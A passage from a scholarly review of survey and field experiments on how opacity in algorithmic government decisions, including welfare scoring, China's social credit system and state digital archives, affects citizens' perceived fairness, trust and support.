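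People using the police tool were in a more comfortable position than Ruth, because they came as victims seeking help and the worst the tool could do was advise them against filing a report. These experiments do not show whether a paragraph of explanation would work as well on people the police suspect.

Evidence suggests that explaining how an algorithm works has modest effects on its own. *Explaining Algorithms* (Boulu-Reshef and Louafi, 2026) surveyed nationally representative samples of adults in France, Germany and Italy. Each person evaluated six algorithmic systems, in finance, health, public services, employment, online shopping and digital media. Some read a neutral description, and others read the same description with a non-technical explanation of how the system works. The explanation made people somewhat more willing to let the system decide, but worries persisted, especially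 about privacy. Most of the gain came from people liking the systems better, and less from changes in their beliefs about them. That breakdown depends on statistical assumptions, because the study randomized the explanations but not the attitudes.

Explanations may not work at all for some audiences. In *Just Like I Thought*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen gave Dutch police officers recommendations from a realistic mock system for predictive policing. The officers trusted and followed the recommendations that agreed with their professional intuition, and adding explanations made no difference. An explanation can sway citizens who read about an unfamiliar system because they have little else to go on, but officers already have a view of where crime happens. Many automated decisions, as the term is used here, pass through an official who could overrule the machine. If officials behave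 like these officers, an explanation won't help them catch a mistaken score that matches their suspicions.

### When the result counts for more

Everyone in the police experiment got the same recommendation, and every letter in the German daycare case was a refusal. Because these studies varied the explanation and kept the result fixed, they can show that explanations matter, but not how much they matter compared with whether the result is favorable.

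Esch and colleagues varied both the result and the explanation. Getting the preferred result mattered far more than anything else, while explanations made no detectable difference, even to people who lost. They measured trust in the AI with two questions on a five-point scale and also asked about fairness, acceptance and willingness to use the system. On average, they found no sign of the inverted U they had expected, in which a short summary would work better than either no explanation or technical detail.

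The kind of explanation they used probably accounts for some of this. Participants read it before they learned the result, and it described in general terms what the AI took into account. In the work-allocation scenario, for example, the short version listed the desired task, the person's qualifications and their preferred way of working, weighed against the places available. The researchers acknowledge that they explained how the AI decided but not why it reached a particular result. So the experiment is evidence against process transparency, while the German letters are evidence for rationale transparency. This distinction doesn't fully reconcile the findings, because Henning and Langenbach's general rule, which is also closer to process, raised fairness ratings by 0.34 to 0.48 points.

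The statistics also don't rule out a small effect. A Bayes factor depends on how large an effect the analysts consider plausible before they see the data. Esch and colleagues used their software's default assumptions, which are broad, and broad assumptions tend to favour "no effect" over a very small effect. Their finding is therefore strong evidence against a large effect of process explanations, but weaker evidence against an effect as modest as the one in France, Germany and Italy.

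Participants' views of the task also mattered. Before each scenario, they rated the task on a scale from entirely human to entirely mechanical. The average rating for every scenario was near the middle, but individuals disagreed widely. Those who thought a task more mechanical rated the AI as fairer, trusted it more and were more willing to accept its decision. Someone who believes that allocating kindergarten places takes human understanding may not be much impressed by an explanation of how the software does it. Among participants who lost, how they saw the task affected their view of the result most strongly in the group that had read the long technical explanation.

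Other work suggests that people want different things when a decision goes against them. *Holding AI Accountable Like Herding Cats* (2026) reports three survey experiments with 1,135 participants in China. Accountability mattered most for perceived legitimacy when the AI's decision brought people a loss, and effectiveness mattered more when it brought them a gain. Esch and colleagues looked for this pattern and did not find it, but accountability is more than explanation, because it implies that someone has to answer for the decision. A person in Ruth's position may care less about an explanation of how the score works than about whether anyone will be held responsible for a mistake.

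*AI and Collective Decisions* (2026) reports comments from participants who tried different versions of an AI-assisted process for group decisions. One described how losing changed their view of the process: "when it passed, great; when it fails, I question legitimacy". Another, whose group was told only that a majority had supported the proposal, complained, "That's not a reason." Others asked for a sentence or two on why a proposal had failed. These are remarks by a few people in one study, so they don't show how common such reactions are. But they suggest that the placebo in the German letters might work less well on people who had taken part in the process and cared about the result.

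The purpose of a system can also matter more than its openness. Haim and Yogev (2025) ran a conjoint experiment in the United States for *What Do People Want From Algorithms?*. In this kind of experiment, people judge packages of features that a computer combines at random. Each of the 1,213 participants evaluated five proposals for using an algorithm in a government programme. The proposals varied in nine respects, including the policy area, the system's accuracy and whether people would get an explanation. Because the combinations are random, the researchers can average over the other features to calculate how much a single one, such as the right to a hearing, changes people's ratings.

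The policy area mattered most for whether people found a proposal fair and acceptable, while accuracy mattered most for whether they thought it efficient. Explanations, advance notice, the chance of a hearing and human involvement also raised acceptability. In Haim and Yogev's view, all these features treat the person as an individual with something to contribute. This fits procedural fairness theory well and helps correct studies that test explanations alone, since an explanation is more useful to someone who can reply to it.

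However, the ranking of features in a conjoint experiment depends on which versions of each feature the researchers include. If the policy areas range from mild to alarming while the explanations range from none to a short notice, policy area will rank higher largely because of that choice. The comparison between results and explanations in the experiment by Esch and colleagues has the same problem. Getting or not getting the desired garden plot is as large a difference in outcome as the scenario allows. The explanations ranged from a blank screen to a long technical account, but none gave the reason for a person's own result, so the difference in explanation could have been larger.

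Transparency appears more important when people are asked about it directly. Biały and colleagues cite a 2024 survey in Portugal in which openness and firm rules ranked above all other factors that might lead people to trust a public administration's use of AI. People may value transparency as a principle and still pay little attention to it when they judge a decision that has just gone for or against them. A government that relied on such surveys would probably overestimate how much trust it could gain by publishing information.

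### Invented letters, paid volunteers and reasons nobody can check

The decisions in these letter experiments had no real consequences for participants. Esch and colleagues tried harder than most to make the situation feel real. Participants chose usernames, watched a countdown while 40 supposed others joined the session, and received an official-looking notice of the result. But they knew that the AI was only on trial and that its decisions would not affect them. The German letters contain a small clue to what real stakes might do. Participants with children rated the daycare decision 0.15 points less fair than those without children, while parenthood made no significant difference in the other two cases. Some personal connection to the problem was enough to lower ratings a little, even though the mother in the daycare case was invented.

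It is hard to guess how real stakes would change the effect of explanations. On the performance view, losing the money would outweigh everything else. On the principal-agent view, a reason would become more valuable because Ruth could use it in an appeal. Participants in a letter experiment have nothing to appeal, so they can't value a reason for its usefulness, which may be what matters most to people who receive one in real life. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* describes Smart Check, an Amsterdam pilot that gave welfare applications a risk score and often offered applicants neither a clear reason nor an effective way to contest the suspicion. No experiment in this group reproduces a situation in which a missing reason leaves a person unable to defend themselves.

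Smart Check also disproportionately flagged immigrants, women and parents, which points to a problem with online panels. Matching volunteers to the population by age, gender and education, as Henning and Langenbach's panel company did, doesn't ensure that a sample includes enough people who are on benefits, have a poor command of the language, or have already had trouble with the authorities. In the experiment with German letters, participants with more knowledge or experience of the area rated the decisions as fairer, but the opposite might be true of people who have been wrongly accused. Researchers also exclude careless participants to keep their data reliable. Esch and colleagues excluded 191 of their 1,202 recruits for failing attention checks. This is sensible, but it may remove people who skim official letters, who are among those a welfare office most needs to reach.

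The experiments also measure responses within minutes, so they don't show whether a gain of 1.2 points on a fairness scale lasts. Ruth would have had six weeks without payments to reread her letter, show it to friends and find out whether the stated reason was correct. A good reason might become more convincing in that time, because she could check it against her rent agreements, while the phrase "applicable regulations" would probably lose whatever comfort it had given her. If so, the ranking of explanations in the table above may understate the advantage of specific reasons over empty ones.

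A related problem is that most of these studies treat any rise in trust as good. *Even explanations will not help in trusting* (2025), on AI in predictive policing, proposes a different goal, "appropriate trust", which depends on whether the system deserves it. Henning and Langenbach could not have measured this, because their five letters include an empty reason but no false reason, and no true reason that would embarrass the authority, such as "We flagged your claim because people in your neighbourhood often make mistakes on this form." A study that added both kinds of letter and let participants look up the facts could show whether people reward offices for telling the truth or merely for giving a reason.

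## Experiments that measure trust in government itself

The letter experiments don't show whether opacity reduces trust in the government itself as well as in a single decision. Testing this requires asking people about the government, and few studies could have done so, since only 21 of the 251 that Biały and colleagues reviewed concerned public administration. The most direct test comes from Britain, where Wuttke and colleagues tested their principal-agent account of AI in government on 1,198 people.

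### Five descriptions of the same office

Participants came from an online panel and resembled the British population in sex, age and political affiliation. Each read three short texts, on tax administration, welfare benefits and bail decisions, and answered the same questions after each. Each participant saw one of five versions, assigned at random.

One version described human officials doing the work slowly and with occasional mistakes. Another described an AI system doing it quickly, consistently and cheaply. The other three repeated this favourable description, and each added a paragraph about one of the three weaknesses the theory identifies: opacity, dependency or poor contestability.

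Wuttke and colleagues measured trust in government by asking participants how much they agreed, from 1 to 7, that the government always acts in its citizens' best interests and that it makes quick and good decisions. They measured loss of control the same way, using statements such as one that "anonymous forces" make the decisions that affect one's life. The last column of the table comes from a pre-test in which 301 other people said whether it is difficult to scrutinise how the government reaches its decisions.

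| What participants read | Trust in government | Loss of control | Government hard to scrutinise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human officials | 3.21 | 4.14 | 4.18 |
| AI with benefits | 3.71 | 4.50 | 4.54 |
| AI with benefits, but opaque | 2.66 | 5.43 | 5.18 |
| AI with benefits, but the state depends on it | 2.70 | 5.43 | 5.01 |
| AI with benefits, but hard to challenge | 2.76 | 5.36 | 5.10 |

Reading about the benefits of AI raised trust in government by half a point compared with reading about human officials, though participants also felt slightly less in control. With the opacity paragraph added, trust was 0.55 points below the level for human officials. Wuttke and colleagues had committed to this second comparison in advance, but it understates the effect of the paragraph because the human text differs from the opacity text in many other ways. The two AI texts differ only in the added paragraph,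 which lowered trust by just over a point, more than a sixth of the scale.

Support for government use of AI also fell. Among participants who read about human officials, 45.4% wanted the state to use more AI. Among those who read one of the three warnings, between 65.6% and 70.5% wanted the state to use less, depending on the warning.

The opacity text lowered trust in all three policy areas. Trust on welfare started lower than in the other areas, at 2.97, and fell to 2.57. The warnings about dependency and contestability had smaller effects on welfare, of 0.24 and 0.20 points, which could be due to chance. These results don't show that opacity matters most for trust on welfare, because each estimate has a margin of error of about a quarter of a point.

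### Which part of the paragraph did the damage

The opacity paragraph describes more than opacity. In the welfare version, participants read that no one can trace how the AI weighs an application, that the developer refuses to disclose its data and rules, and that even the welfare administration doesn't know how the system decides. They also read that critics suspect the system of disadvantaging single parents, minorities and people from certain neighbourhoods, and that rejected applicants get a standard letter with generic reasons. Wuttke and colleagues say the paragraph also covers data privacy concerns, but the printed versions don't mention them.

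The participant therefore learned about complexity, commercial secrecy, missing reasons and suspected discrimination all at once. Someone who would tolerate a system nobody can explain might not tolerate one that seems to discriminate against single parents.

Some of the wording in the texts is also close to the wording of the trust questions. The bail version ends by saying that the lack of insight into the system is "undermining public trust", so a participant who then reports less trust may be partly repeating what they have just read. The favorable results have the same problem, because the tax and welfare texts stress how fast the AI works and one of the two trust statements is about whether the government makes quick decisions.

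Participants in the pre-test responded similarly to the three warnings. All three made the government seem harder to scrutinise, the opacity text by 1.00 point, the contestability text by 0.92 and the dependency text by 0.83. The opacity text also lowered people's belief that they could challenge an unfair decision by 0.80 points, nearly as much as the contestability text did (0.90). All three texts seem to have given people the same impression of a state that has handed over control. The dependency texts on tax and welfare also describe decisions that appear "non-transparent". All three warnings lowered trust by about half a point, which is good evidence that this impression damages trust but doesn't show the effect of opacity by itself.

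A cleaner experiment would compare a system that nobody can explain, but that outside auditors have found accurate and even-handed, with the same system accompanied by explanations. It would also include a human office with similar faults. In the British texts the officials are slow and inconsistent, but no one accuses them of hiding their rules from the public, so part of the fall in trust may be people's reaction to any badly run office.

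Participants may also have been rating the imagined government rather than their real one. Each text began by asking them to imagine that their country's system worked in a certain way, and the trust statements began "In this country". A participant might give the Britain in the text a low score and still trust the real one as much as before. Participants answered straight after reading, and half of them finished the whole survey within 6.5 minutes.

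Even so, the texts accounted for only about 8% of the variation in trust. Stable differences between people, who each answered three times, accounted for roughly half.

The experiment therefore supports the principal-agent account, in which learning about a system is enough to lower trust. Its participants didn't receive a letter or lose an allowance, so it can't show whether Ruth Haldane's anger at the welfare office would spread to the government.

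### Promises of ethical AI

In *Governmental AI projects and perceived trustworthiness*, Kleizen, van Dooren and Verhoest tested in Belgium whether reassuring texts raise trust. They modelled the texts on how governments describe their safeguards.

All participants read that the federal government uses AI to spot damaged roads, pick out tax returns that may be fraudulent, and follow crowds at events through their mobile phones. They also read that independent experts had doubts about privacy, and that the complexity of AI sometimes makes it unclear why a program reaches a decision. Some groups then read a promise from the government. In one experiment, it promised to make its AI's decisions completely explainable, to hire data lawyers to supervise the projects, or to limit the data it used. In the other, it promised that knowledgeable civil servants would check every outcome, that risky projects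 would face extra checks for discrimination, or that a tamper-proof record would show who had looked at the data.

*DIGI4FED Final Report* (Tan, Kleizen and colleagues, 2022) describes two experiments, with 1,269 and 756 participants, in which no promise, alone or combined with others, had a robust positive effect on trust or on support for the policy. One experiment had twelve groups and the other had eight, so each group had only about a hundred people, too few to detect a small difference between any two groups. But half the groups in the first experiment read the promise of explainability, so a large effect of that promise would have been easy to detect.

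Even the control group in these experiments had read that AI decisions can be hard to understand, so the experiments tested whether a promise repairs damage to trust, not whether opacity causes it. They are therefore not the reverse of the British experiment. Tan and colleagues write of trust in government, but the charts in *Considering fairness in a broader sense*, a presentation of the early results, show participants' trust in the project, which is a narrower outcome.

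Participants arrived with their general trust in government already formed. Kleizen and colleagues found that existing attitudes predicted views of the projects far better than any text did. People who worried about privacy or felt they belonged to a group that faces discrimination were more negative throughout. One participant described having benefits withheld because a computer had swapped a date with their mother's. A sentence about extra checks would be unlikely to reassure someone with that experience.

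The German letters gave specific reasons that people could check, as O'Neill recommends, and those reasons did raise ratings. The Belgian government only promised that reasons would exist. The two sets of results are only loosely comparable, however, because the German researchers asked about fairness and the Belgian researchers asked about trust in a project.

Tan and colleagues also found a case where openness reduced trust. They told 402 people about a planned platform through which public bodies would exchange data. Those who also saw a list of the types of data to be shared trusted the government less. When participants could choose which types to share, trust was level with the control group's. Seeing the list seems to have alarmed people by making the exchange concrete, while having a choice reassured them. This agrees with the British finding that feelings of control matter, and suggests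 that an agency may lose trust if it discloses more without giving people any power to respond.

Two further Belgian experiments tested how bad news affects trust. In one, 266 people read about the data exchange, and some also read that a Dutch court had struck down the law behind a fraud-detection programme because it lacked privacy and transparency safeguards. This news lowered trust in the Belgian project. In a later experiment with 402 people, strongly negative articles about AI in government had no more effect on trust than milder ones. Tan and colleagues suspect that the milder articles already contained enough bad news to lower trust in both groups. That would make the two results compatible, but they could not test this explanation.

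Their interviews are consistent with the Dutch news. Officials hoped to earn trust project by project, while campaigning organisations tended to judge government AI as a whole by its best-known failures. If ordinary citizens think like the campaigners, a scandal can make them distrust unrelated projects, and designing those projects carefully will do little to earn their trust.

### What openness does for governments in general

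Research on transparency, which is much older than research on algorithms, offers a rough estimate of how much trust in government depends on openness of any kind. *Can Sunlight Disperse Mistrust?* (Wang and Guan, 2023) combined 436 estimates from 49 studies and found that transparency went with higher trust, with a small average effect size of 0.13. Read as a correlation, it would mean that transparency accounts for less than 2% of the differences in trust between people.

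Wang and Guan found a weaker link between transparency and trust when governments were transparent through computers, for example by publishing on a website, and when they were transparent about how they make decisions. Agencies would usually disclose how an algorithm works under these conditions, so they are more useful here than the average effect. The effect also varied with how much the government disclosed and how favourable the information was to the government, which researchers call its "colour". Neither relationship was linear, so doubling disclosure doesn't double trust.

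Even the small average may overstate the effect of transparency on trust. A systematic review in Ripamonti's *Essays on Transparency and Trust in Government* (2024) found that the effect is inconsistent across research designs and that observational studies often find a positive relationship. In such studies, people who already trust the government may be more willing to believe that it is open. The same problem arises with AI, because people who trust government tend to be more optimistic about its use of AI, according to the OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector*.

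Few of these studies are likely to concern algorithms, and the gain in trust from openness may differ in size from the loss from opacity. Still, transparency in general changes trust in government so little that it would be surprising if one unexplained welfare system changed it by a full point in real life. The British result more plausibly measures how people react to a vivid account of a state that has lost control and may be discriminating.

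### A machine that sets the budget

Opacity might make people doubt a government's right to decide, as well as trust it less. Starke and Lünich study that doubt in *Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making*. In April 2019 they asked 572 members of a German volunteer panel about the European Union's annual budget. All of them saw the same pie chart of spending. Each read that EU politicians had decided on it, that an AI system had decided alone, or that the politicians had passed an AI system's suggestions. The texts clearly described both arrangements with AI as hypothetical.

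Starke and Lünich split perceived legitimacy into three parts: whether people like oneself have a say, whether the process is fair and appropriate, and whether the results are good. Participants gave the politicians only 1.90 on a five-point scale for letting citizens have a say. The AI acting alone scored about half a point lower than the politicians, and the mixed arrangement about a quarter of a point lower. On the fairness of the process and acceptance of the decision, the AI alone scored about a third of a point below the politicians, while the mixed arrangement matched them.

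Putting politicians back in charge of the final decision thus restored perceived fairness and acceptance, but people still felt they had no say. Similarly, when the British participants read only about the AI's benefits, their trust in government rose but their sense of control still fell. In both countries, people could approve of how an AI system performed and still feel they had less say in the decision.

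The German experiment can't show that opacity caused this. Starke and Lünich expected the AI to seem less fair partly because it is a "black box", but they didn't vary what participants knew about how it worked, and critics have long complained that human decisions in the EU are opaque too. Their participants were also better educated than most Germans (nearly 60% had been through higher education), and they answered before ChatGPT was released.

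### Real decisions with a little money at stake

Participants in the experiments above judged a description, whereas American workers in a field experiment faced a decision that affected their own pay. In February 2023 the researchers invited 2,375 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to do what looked like ordinary paid work, and 1,502 stayed to the end.

The workers first answered a survey that included their views on using algorithms for public decisions such as parole, food stamps and police patrols. They then learned about two available tasks, one paying $1 and the other paying $3 and supposedly suited to people who were good at seeing the bigger picture. Three days later they were invited to see which task they had been given. Some were told that an algorithm had assigned it, and others that a named member of staff had. Chance decided whether they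 got the task they wanted, and both tasks in fact involved rating the tone of the same number of comments, eight. Four to seven days later, an apparently unrelated employer asked them about public policy again.

Workers assigned by the algorithm were less satisfied and put less effort into the job. But the algorithm had no detectable effect on their support for algorithms in public policy, even among those it had rejected for the better-paid task. Nearly three-quarters of the workers in that group correctly named the algorithm as the decision-maker, so a failure to notice it cannot explain the result.

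Much of this resembles Ruth's position. The workers lost money because of a judgement they couldn't check, and the reason they were given was false, because the researchers had assigned the tasks at random. Some workers turned down by the algorithm objected that it didn't know them, while others turned down by a person asked how that person had decided. Opacity bothered them whether an algorithm or a person made the decision, but they kept this grievance separate from their views on how a government should make decisions.

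Their employer was not the government, however, and the study measured support for algorithms, not trust in the state. Losing $2 is also much less serious than losing six weeks' rent. Distrust caused by a welfare office's bad decision might spread to the government as a whole, because the office belongs to the state. *Building trust through messaging and new e-government services in Kenya* (Chen et al., 2026) found that information about a convenient new digital service generally raised trust in government, which suggests that such a link is possible, at least for good news. The corresponding test with bad news, such as an unexplained refusal, has not been done.

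Another part of the American experiment worked more like the British texts. Workers rated comments about AI's advantages, its dangers or, for comparison, fashion. This did change opinions, and the differences remained days later. People who read about AI's advantages were 12 percentage points more likely than those who read about fashion to support using AI to decide where to step up enforcement against illegal building, and those who read about its dangers were 8 points less likely. Both sceptics and enthusiasts changed their minds. This suggests that the effect of reading about AI can outlast the few minutes in which Wuttke and colleagues measured it, which answers one objection to the British experiment.

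But the changes were small overall and depended on the subject. Opinions changed most on subjects such as food stamps and homeless shelters, and hardly at all on parole and restraining orders, where workers had been most opposed to algorithms from the start. So reading a single article about an opaque system may change how people see government AI more than personal experience with one does, but mainly on subjects where they don't already have firm views.

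## Experiments on state digital systems in autocracies and democracies

The systems in the British and Belgian experiments had publicly known purposes, even though nobody could see how they worked. A government can also hide a system's purpose. Suppose Ruth Haldane's welfare office scores claims for fraud, as it tells the public, but also secretly stops payments to tenants who have joined a rent protest. Ruth could learn every factor in the fraud score without finding out about the stopped payments. According to the concealment theory, people support such a system only until they discover its hidden purpose.

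Researchers test this by describing a system to all participants and telling some, chosen at random, that the state could use it against its critics. They then usually ask whether people support the system. This doesn't measure whether people think a decision was fair, since the system hasn't judged anyone yet, or whether they trust the government, since someone can reject a data platform and still trust the ministry that proposed it. But the experiments cover China, Russia and Turkey as well as Western countries, and one of them used the same design in five countries.

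### China's social credit system

Much of this research concerns social credit in China. The country has no single national score, although many people elsewhere believe the state gives one to every citizen. SCCEI's *Information Control and Public Support for China's Social Credit System*, a Stanford University research brief, describes how the State Council, China's cabinet, planned a national system for 2020 but ended up with a patchwork. By 2018, 43 city governments were running pilots, each with its own practices.

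Most of the pilots share data between agencies and make little use of advanced algorithms. Officials put people they consider trustworthy on "redlists", which bring rewards, and others on blacklists, which can keep them off trains and out of hotels, good schools and government jobs. Much of the system deals with finance and business, not politics, but at least ten local governments have added rules for punishing protesters and people who petition the authorities with complaints.

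Anyone can understand a blacklist, so the opacity in these studies comes from secrecy, or at least official silence, rather than complexity. Citizens know that the lists exist, but many have not heard that protesting can put someone on one.

### Telling students about the punishments

Opinion surveys in China have found that almost 80% of citizens support social credit. In *Information Control and Public Support for Social Credit Systems in China*, Xu, Kostka and Cao (2022) tested whether this support depends on people lacking information about the system. In 2019 they ran an experiment with 750 students at three universities in the east, north and west of the country. One group read that the system can punish a drunk driver who causes an accident, which presents it as a way of keeping order. A second group read that it can punish a citizen who criticises the government, a third read both,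 and a control group read neither.

Support averaged 7.5 out of 10. Reading about the punished critic lowered it by 12%, or about 0.9 points if that is a share of the average, so the typical student still leaned towards the system. Reading about the drunk driver did not raise support, probably because the students had already seen many positive reports. The researchers also read 646 reports on social credit from China's three most important state media outlets. Only 2.8% of them, about 18, were negative, and only one article mentioned possible political repression, in a single sentence.

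The fall was larger among students who got their information only from state media. The concealment theory predicts this, since those students had the most to learn. But they weren't randomly assigned to their news sources, so they may have differed from the others in ways besides what they knew. The same caution applies to a nationwide survey of 2,028 internet users, in which people who had learned about social credit from state media supported it more. They may have believed the coverage, or people who like the government may watch more state media.

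The internet survey also suggests that some people support social credit for reasons unrelated to concealment. People who thought others untrustworthy were keener on it because they hoped it would make society more honest. When asked about a friend with a low score, 62% said they would see the friend differently or hesitate to think well of them. The system gives these people information they want about strangers.

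The students' reaction is hard to interpret because the news about the critic was both hidden and bad. They may have disliked the repression, or they may have resented not having been told about it. To separate the two, researchers would have to describe the same punishment to everyone, but tell half that the government had published the rule and half that it had kept the rule quiet. None of the experiments on hidden uses did this. They show how support changes when opacity ends, which is not quite the same as how opacity affects trust while it lasts.

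The students might also have been responding to the text's critical tone. Xu, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *Media framing and public support for China's social credit system*, provide some evidence against this. They gave 1,600 people in China either a Western or a Chinese account of social credit, and told them that it monitored either financial or social behaviour. Support was lower under the Western account among people told that the system monitored social behaviour, but about the same under either account among those told that it monitored financial behaviour. So people objected to the system's extension from financial to social behaviour, not just to a hostile description of it.

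### The same experiment in five countries

Evidence from China alone cannot show whether regime type matters. Karpa and Rochlitz (2024), in *Authoritarian Surveillance and Public Support for Digital Governance Solutions*, tested the same idea in five other countries. Interviewers telephoned 2,462 people in Russia in October 2022. A month earlier, 1,000 people in each of Estonia, Germany, Turkey and the United States had answered online.

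Participants heard about a "unified state digital archive" that would hold data on every citizen and make dealing with the government easier. They also heard that the state could combine this data with other sources, such as street cameras, to find and prosecute people who violate law and order. The control group heard only this description. Other participants also heard an example of someone the system could ban from public transport: a person who had broken a playground bench, a person who had taken part in an unauthorised protest, or both. Because the Russian authorities had forbidden all anti-government protests, Russians would have understood the protester as a dissident.

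| Country | Type, according to Karpa and Rochlitz | Approval in the control group | Effect of the protest example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | Autocracy | 70.1% | Fell to 45.9% |
| Turkey | Hybrid | 66.7% | Statistically significant fall |
| Estonia | Democracy | 74.8% | Statistically significant fall |
| Germany | Democracy | 65.9% | Statistically significant fall |
| United States | Democracy | 45.9% | Smaller fall, possibly due to chance |

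The fall of 24 percentage points in Russia is large, but the average answer changed less. On a four-point scale from "would definitely disapprove" to "would definitely approve", it fell by 8.8% from 2.7, or about a quarter of a point. The average would fall by that much if one Russian in four moved a single step, from "would rather approve" to "would rather not approve". The protest example seems to have turned many mild supporters into mild opponents.

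Russians objected much less to the bench example, and 67.3% still approved after hearing it. Among those who heard about both the bench and the protest, 59.6% approved, well above the share among those who heard about the protest alone. Karpa and Rochlitz suggest that the bench example may have eased people's fear that the system was mainly for political repression. If so, a government does not need to keep a repressive use entirely secret, because it can soften the reaction by mentioning a popular use alongside it.

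The American result is an average of opposite reactions. Americans aged 60 and over were more in favour of the system when they heard that it could punish protesters, while Americans with liberal political views were less in favour. Revealing a hidden use apparently reduces support only among people who object to that use. Americans also approved of the system much less to begin with, at the same level as the Russians who had just heard about the protester. They may have already assumed that the state would misuse such a system, and so learned little from the example.

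Karpa and Rochlitz found no firm evidence that regime type affects approval. The highest and lowest approval figures both came from democracies, so approval did not rise or fall steadily with political freedom. Reactions to the protest example were broadly similar in an autocracy, a hybrid regime and two of the three democracies. This is the most direct evidence available on the question, and it counts against the idea that only citizens of democracies care how the state uses their data.

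The experiment is weaker evidence that reactions were equal across countries. Each country's 1,000 participants were divided among four versions, so only about 250 heard the protest example. A fall in approval between two groups of that size has a margin of error of roughly 9 percentage points, and the margin for the difference between two countries' falls is about 12. Approval could therefore have fallen ten points further in Turkey than in Germany, or the reverse, without the experiment detecting it. Adding participants would fix this, but the small number of countries would still be a problem. Estonia differs from Russia in wealth, size and history as well as elections, and any of these could have hidden or produced a difference.

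The protest example also meant different things in different countries. German participants may have thought of climate activists blocking a road, and Americans of student demonstrations. Although identical wording makes the questionnaires comparable, people in Germany and Russia were not reacting to the same event.

Russians who relied on state-controlled media approved of the system more than those who relied on online media, whichever version they heard. But the protest example did not lower approval by a detectably different amount in the two groups. This fits poorly with concealment theory, which predicts a bigger fall among people who knew less, as in the experiment with Chinese students. Viewers of Russian state television may already have known about the state's powers and minded them less, but nobody has tested this.

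In the four online surveys, people who were satisfied with public services were more likely to approve of the archive, whereas substitution theory predicts that people who are badly served by officials will welcome a digital replacement. In Russia, recent good or bad experiences with services made no difference. But the archive left the same government in charge, and people who think officials control the software have no reason to expect better from it.

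### Losing a sense of security

In *Knowing Is Disturbing*, Guo and Kostka looked beyond support for a system to how people feel when they learn that the state is watching. In the summer of 2023, 4,507 people in mainland China read an online story about the daily life of a person named Xiao Zhang. The control version mentioned no monitoring or censorship. The other eight described surveillance, censorship or both, either as affecting everyone or as targeting Xiao Zhang personally. Participants rated how strongly they would feel each of ten emotions in Xiao Zhang's place.

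Positive feelings fell in all eight versions, most when both surveillance and censorship targeted Xiao Zhang. Negative feelings rose clearly in only three, all of which included surveillance of Xiao Zhang personally. Guo and Kostka estimate that the loss of feelings such as happiness and security accounted for 40% to 80% of the effect on people's attitudes, and the rise in negative feelings for only 3% to 10%. This estimate holds only if nothing else links people's emotions to their attitudes. If it does hold, exposing digital control more often makes people less comfortable with the state than angry at it.

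Guo and Kostka then asked participants to judge the monitoring as if they were Xiao Zhang, and also to judge the government's real digital policies. Attitudes clearly worsened in the story. Attitudes towards the real policies, the closest this experiment comes to measuring attitudes towards the actual state, barely changed, and most of the changes could have been due to chance.

The researchers consider two explanations: participants may have been cautious about criticising actual policy, or they may have reassured themselves that the state watches other people. Their answers about real policies were on average 4.9% more positive than their answers about the story, which Guo and Kostka take as a sign of moderate self-censorship. A simpler possibility is that participants had no reason to change their minds about the government, because a story about an invented person contains little evidence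 about what it really does. The British experiment had the same difficulty, because its participants judged an imagined government.

Guo and Kostka's 50 interviews in ten Chinese cities support the first explanation in at least some cases. Interviewees reacted strongly to monitoring that affected them personally. One was disgusted that the messaging app WeChat was monitoring private conversations. Several were relaxed about street cameras, and one remarked that "only criminals will mind". But Guo and Kostka's *Appendices for Knowing is Disturbing* describe four interviews in which people were tense and evasive, and which the interviewer noted by hand instead of recording. As examples they cite two interviewees who had said that public cameras didn't bother them. Their calm may have been genuine, but fear could also explain it.

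### Who answers, and what they will admit

A quarter of the people in Guo and Kostka's experiment belonged to the Communist Party, compared with 7% of the population. About 62% had a university education, compared with 18%, and 8% lived in rural areas, compared with 36%. Most joined the survey through advertisements in mobile apps and games, in return for points or other small rewards.

Random assignment still makes the comparison between the nine stories fair for the people who took part. Whether the results apply to others depends on the sample's make-up only if groups react differently. Suppose a story lowers approval by 4 points among Party members and 8 points among everyone else. A sample with 25% Party members would show an average fall of 7 points, while the true figure for a population with 7% would be 7.7, so even this striking surplus of Party members would hardly change the result.

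Education could matter more. If the story lowered approval by 8 points among graduates and 4 among everyone else, for example, approval would fall by about 6.5 points in the sample but only 4.7 in the population. Guo and Kostka found that better-educated participants and those who followed foreign news reacted most strongly, while Party membership made less difference. Their figures may therefore overstate how strongly a typical Chinese citizen would react. The 750 students in the earlier experiment were even less typical, but among them, those who relied on state media reacted most. The two Chinese studies therefore provide conflicting evidence on whether better-informed or worse-informed people react more to disclosure.

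Preference falsification is a more serious threat in these experiments than in those that compare letters, where similar caution in every group cancels out. Here, some participants read that the state punishes its critics and are then invited to criticise it. If this makes them more cautious than the control group, they will hide some of their disapproval and the measured fall will be too small.

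Guo and Kostka also expect that they underestimated the effect. They cite studies suggesting that Chinese citizens overstate their support for the regime or trust in the government by 4% to 28%. Those studies used list experiments, in which people say only how many statements on a list they agree with, so nobody can tell whether they agree with the sensitive one. Participants in Germany and Estonia had much less to fear from answering honestly. If caution weakened the measured reaction in Russia but not in Germany, similar measured reactions would mean that the real reaction was stronger in Russia.

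Karpa and Rochlitz doubt that Russians falsified their answers more than others, because approval in the Russian control group was in the middle of the five countries. This is not very persuasive, since Russians might really have approved less than Germans and raised their answers out of caution. The paper's other evidence is better. Approval fell by 24 points after the protest example, which could not have happened if everyone had been too frightened to object. Karpa and Rochlitz also found no sign that Russians declined to answer more often after one version than another.

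### The Health Code

Real systems offer a check on what people feel able to say in surveys. During the Covid-19 pandemic, a phone app called the Health Code automatically decided what most people in China were allowed to do, and its decisions changed several times a year or several times a week. According to Thornton's *Grid Meets Web*, a green code allowed free movement, yellow meant a week of isolation and red meant two weeks in quarantine. No law clearly required people to install the app, but they needed it because staff at stations, shops and residential compounds asked to see their code.

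A user's Health Code colour depended partly on what they reported about themselves and partly on location data from public transport, entrance scans and phone masts. Local governments supplied much of the rest of the data and could change the rules for assigning colours, as Suzhou did to track particular groups of residents. Cities and provinces ran their own versions of the code and often didn't recognise each other's. Users could see their colour but couldn't trace how it was calculated.

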